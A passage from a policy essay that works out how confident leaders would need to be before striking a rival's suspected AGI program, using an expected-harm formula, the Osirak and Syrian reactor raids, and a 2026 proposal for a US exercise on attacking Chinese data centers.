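
A strike does harm whether or not the program is real. It can kill people, provoke retaliation and start a war. Leaders who want to reduce expected harm should strike only if their confidence that the program exists is higher than:

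harm from the strike ÷ (chance that the strike works × harm from the program)

This is the earlier formula for an alarm threshold, with the strike's harm subtracted from its benefits. Suppose the rival's program would do 100 units of harm and a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping it.

| Harm from the strike | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 60 | No confidence is enough |

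Now suppose that a nuclear war would be five times as harmful as the program, or 500 units. A strike with a 5 percent chance of starting one would do 25 units of expected harm from that risk alone, so leaders would need to be at least 50 percent sure. If the chance of war were 10 percent, they would need to be certain.

Few signs could make them that sure. Even an order setting an AGI goal, a deadline and a chain of command, the sign in the warning table that best distinguishes a crash program from industrial policy, would raise the estimate for China from 2 percent to only about 48 percent. That estimate covers only whether a program exists. If the program had a one-in-three chance of reaching AGI, its expected harm would fall to a third and every figure in the right-hand column would triple. A strike that did 5 units of harm would then need 30 percent confidence instead of 10, and one that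 did 25 could never be justified.

Supporters of MAIM could object that 100 units is far too low for the loss from a program that might end a country's independence or kill everyone. If the loss is 1,000 units, a nuclear war still counts as 500, and the strike is certain to succeed but has a 5 percent chance of starting that war, the confidence needed to attack falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. Much of the argument over MAIM is about how large the loss would be. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Leaders who believed it would might attack on very thin evidence, even if they were wrong.

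### Osirak and Syria

Israel bombed suspected nuclear weapons projects in Iraq on 7 June 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The first raid destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel had no proof that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. It was under international inspection, and the heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services both opposed the raid. Prime Minister Menachem Begin went ahead partly because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

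The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor. Supporters of the raid say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. After the raid, however, Iraq built up a much larger secret program, including the calutrons that inspectors later missed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack pushed a hesitant Iraqi leadership into a determined effort to build a weapon, which would mean that the raid replaced a reactor inspectors could visit with a hidden program.

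In the Syrian case, American officials wanted more evidence than Israel did. They agreed that the suspect building was a reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, partly because they had found no plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel. President George W. Bush, whose intelligence agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq in 2002, told Israel's prime minister that he could not justify an attack on that basis. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. It did not admit this until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating. No war followed. International inspectors concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

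The United States and Israel had much the same evidence about Syria, but Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, so it was willing to attack with less certainty. American and Chinese leaders could likewise read the same intelligence about an AGI program and reach opposite decisions.

Both raids were also far easier than an attack on an AGI program would be. Each had a single target that would take years to replace, in a country without nuclear weapons. An AGI program might use ten data centers. A finished model is a set of files that its owners can copy, so destroying the building where they trained it would not destroy the model.

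### Rehearsing a decision to intervene

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. According to the South China Morning Post, his report says that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers, possibly before the system was finished. Speaking online a week later, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such a step. He also said planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

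William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the newspaper that attacking data centers over what China might do with them later would be "the height of recklessness". He is right, by the arithmetic above, about any strike based on the evidence available in 2026. His objection is weaker against the exercise itself, because officials who tried to list the evidence they would need might discover, before a crisis, that they had no way to get it.

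However, Chinese analysts who heard of the exercise would have good reason to record it as a sign of hostile intent, and Beijing might respond by hiding and protecting more of its AI industry.

A game designed to test when to intervene should also give players only the information analysts are likely to have, such as an unexplained shortage of chips, a few dozen researchers who have stopped publishing, and a denial from Beijing. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues revealed China's program at the start.
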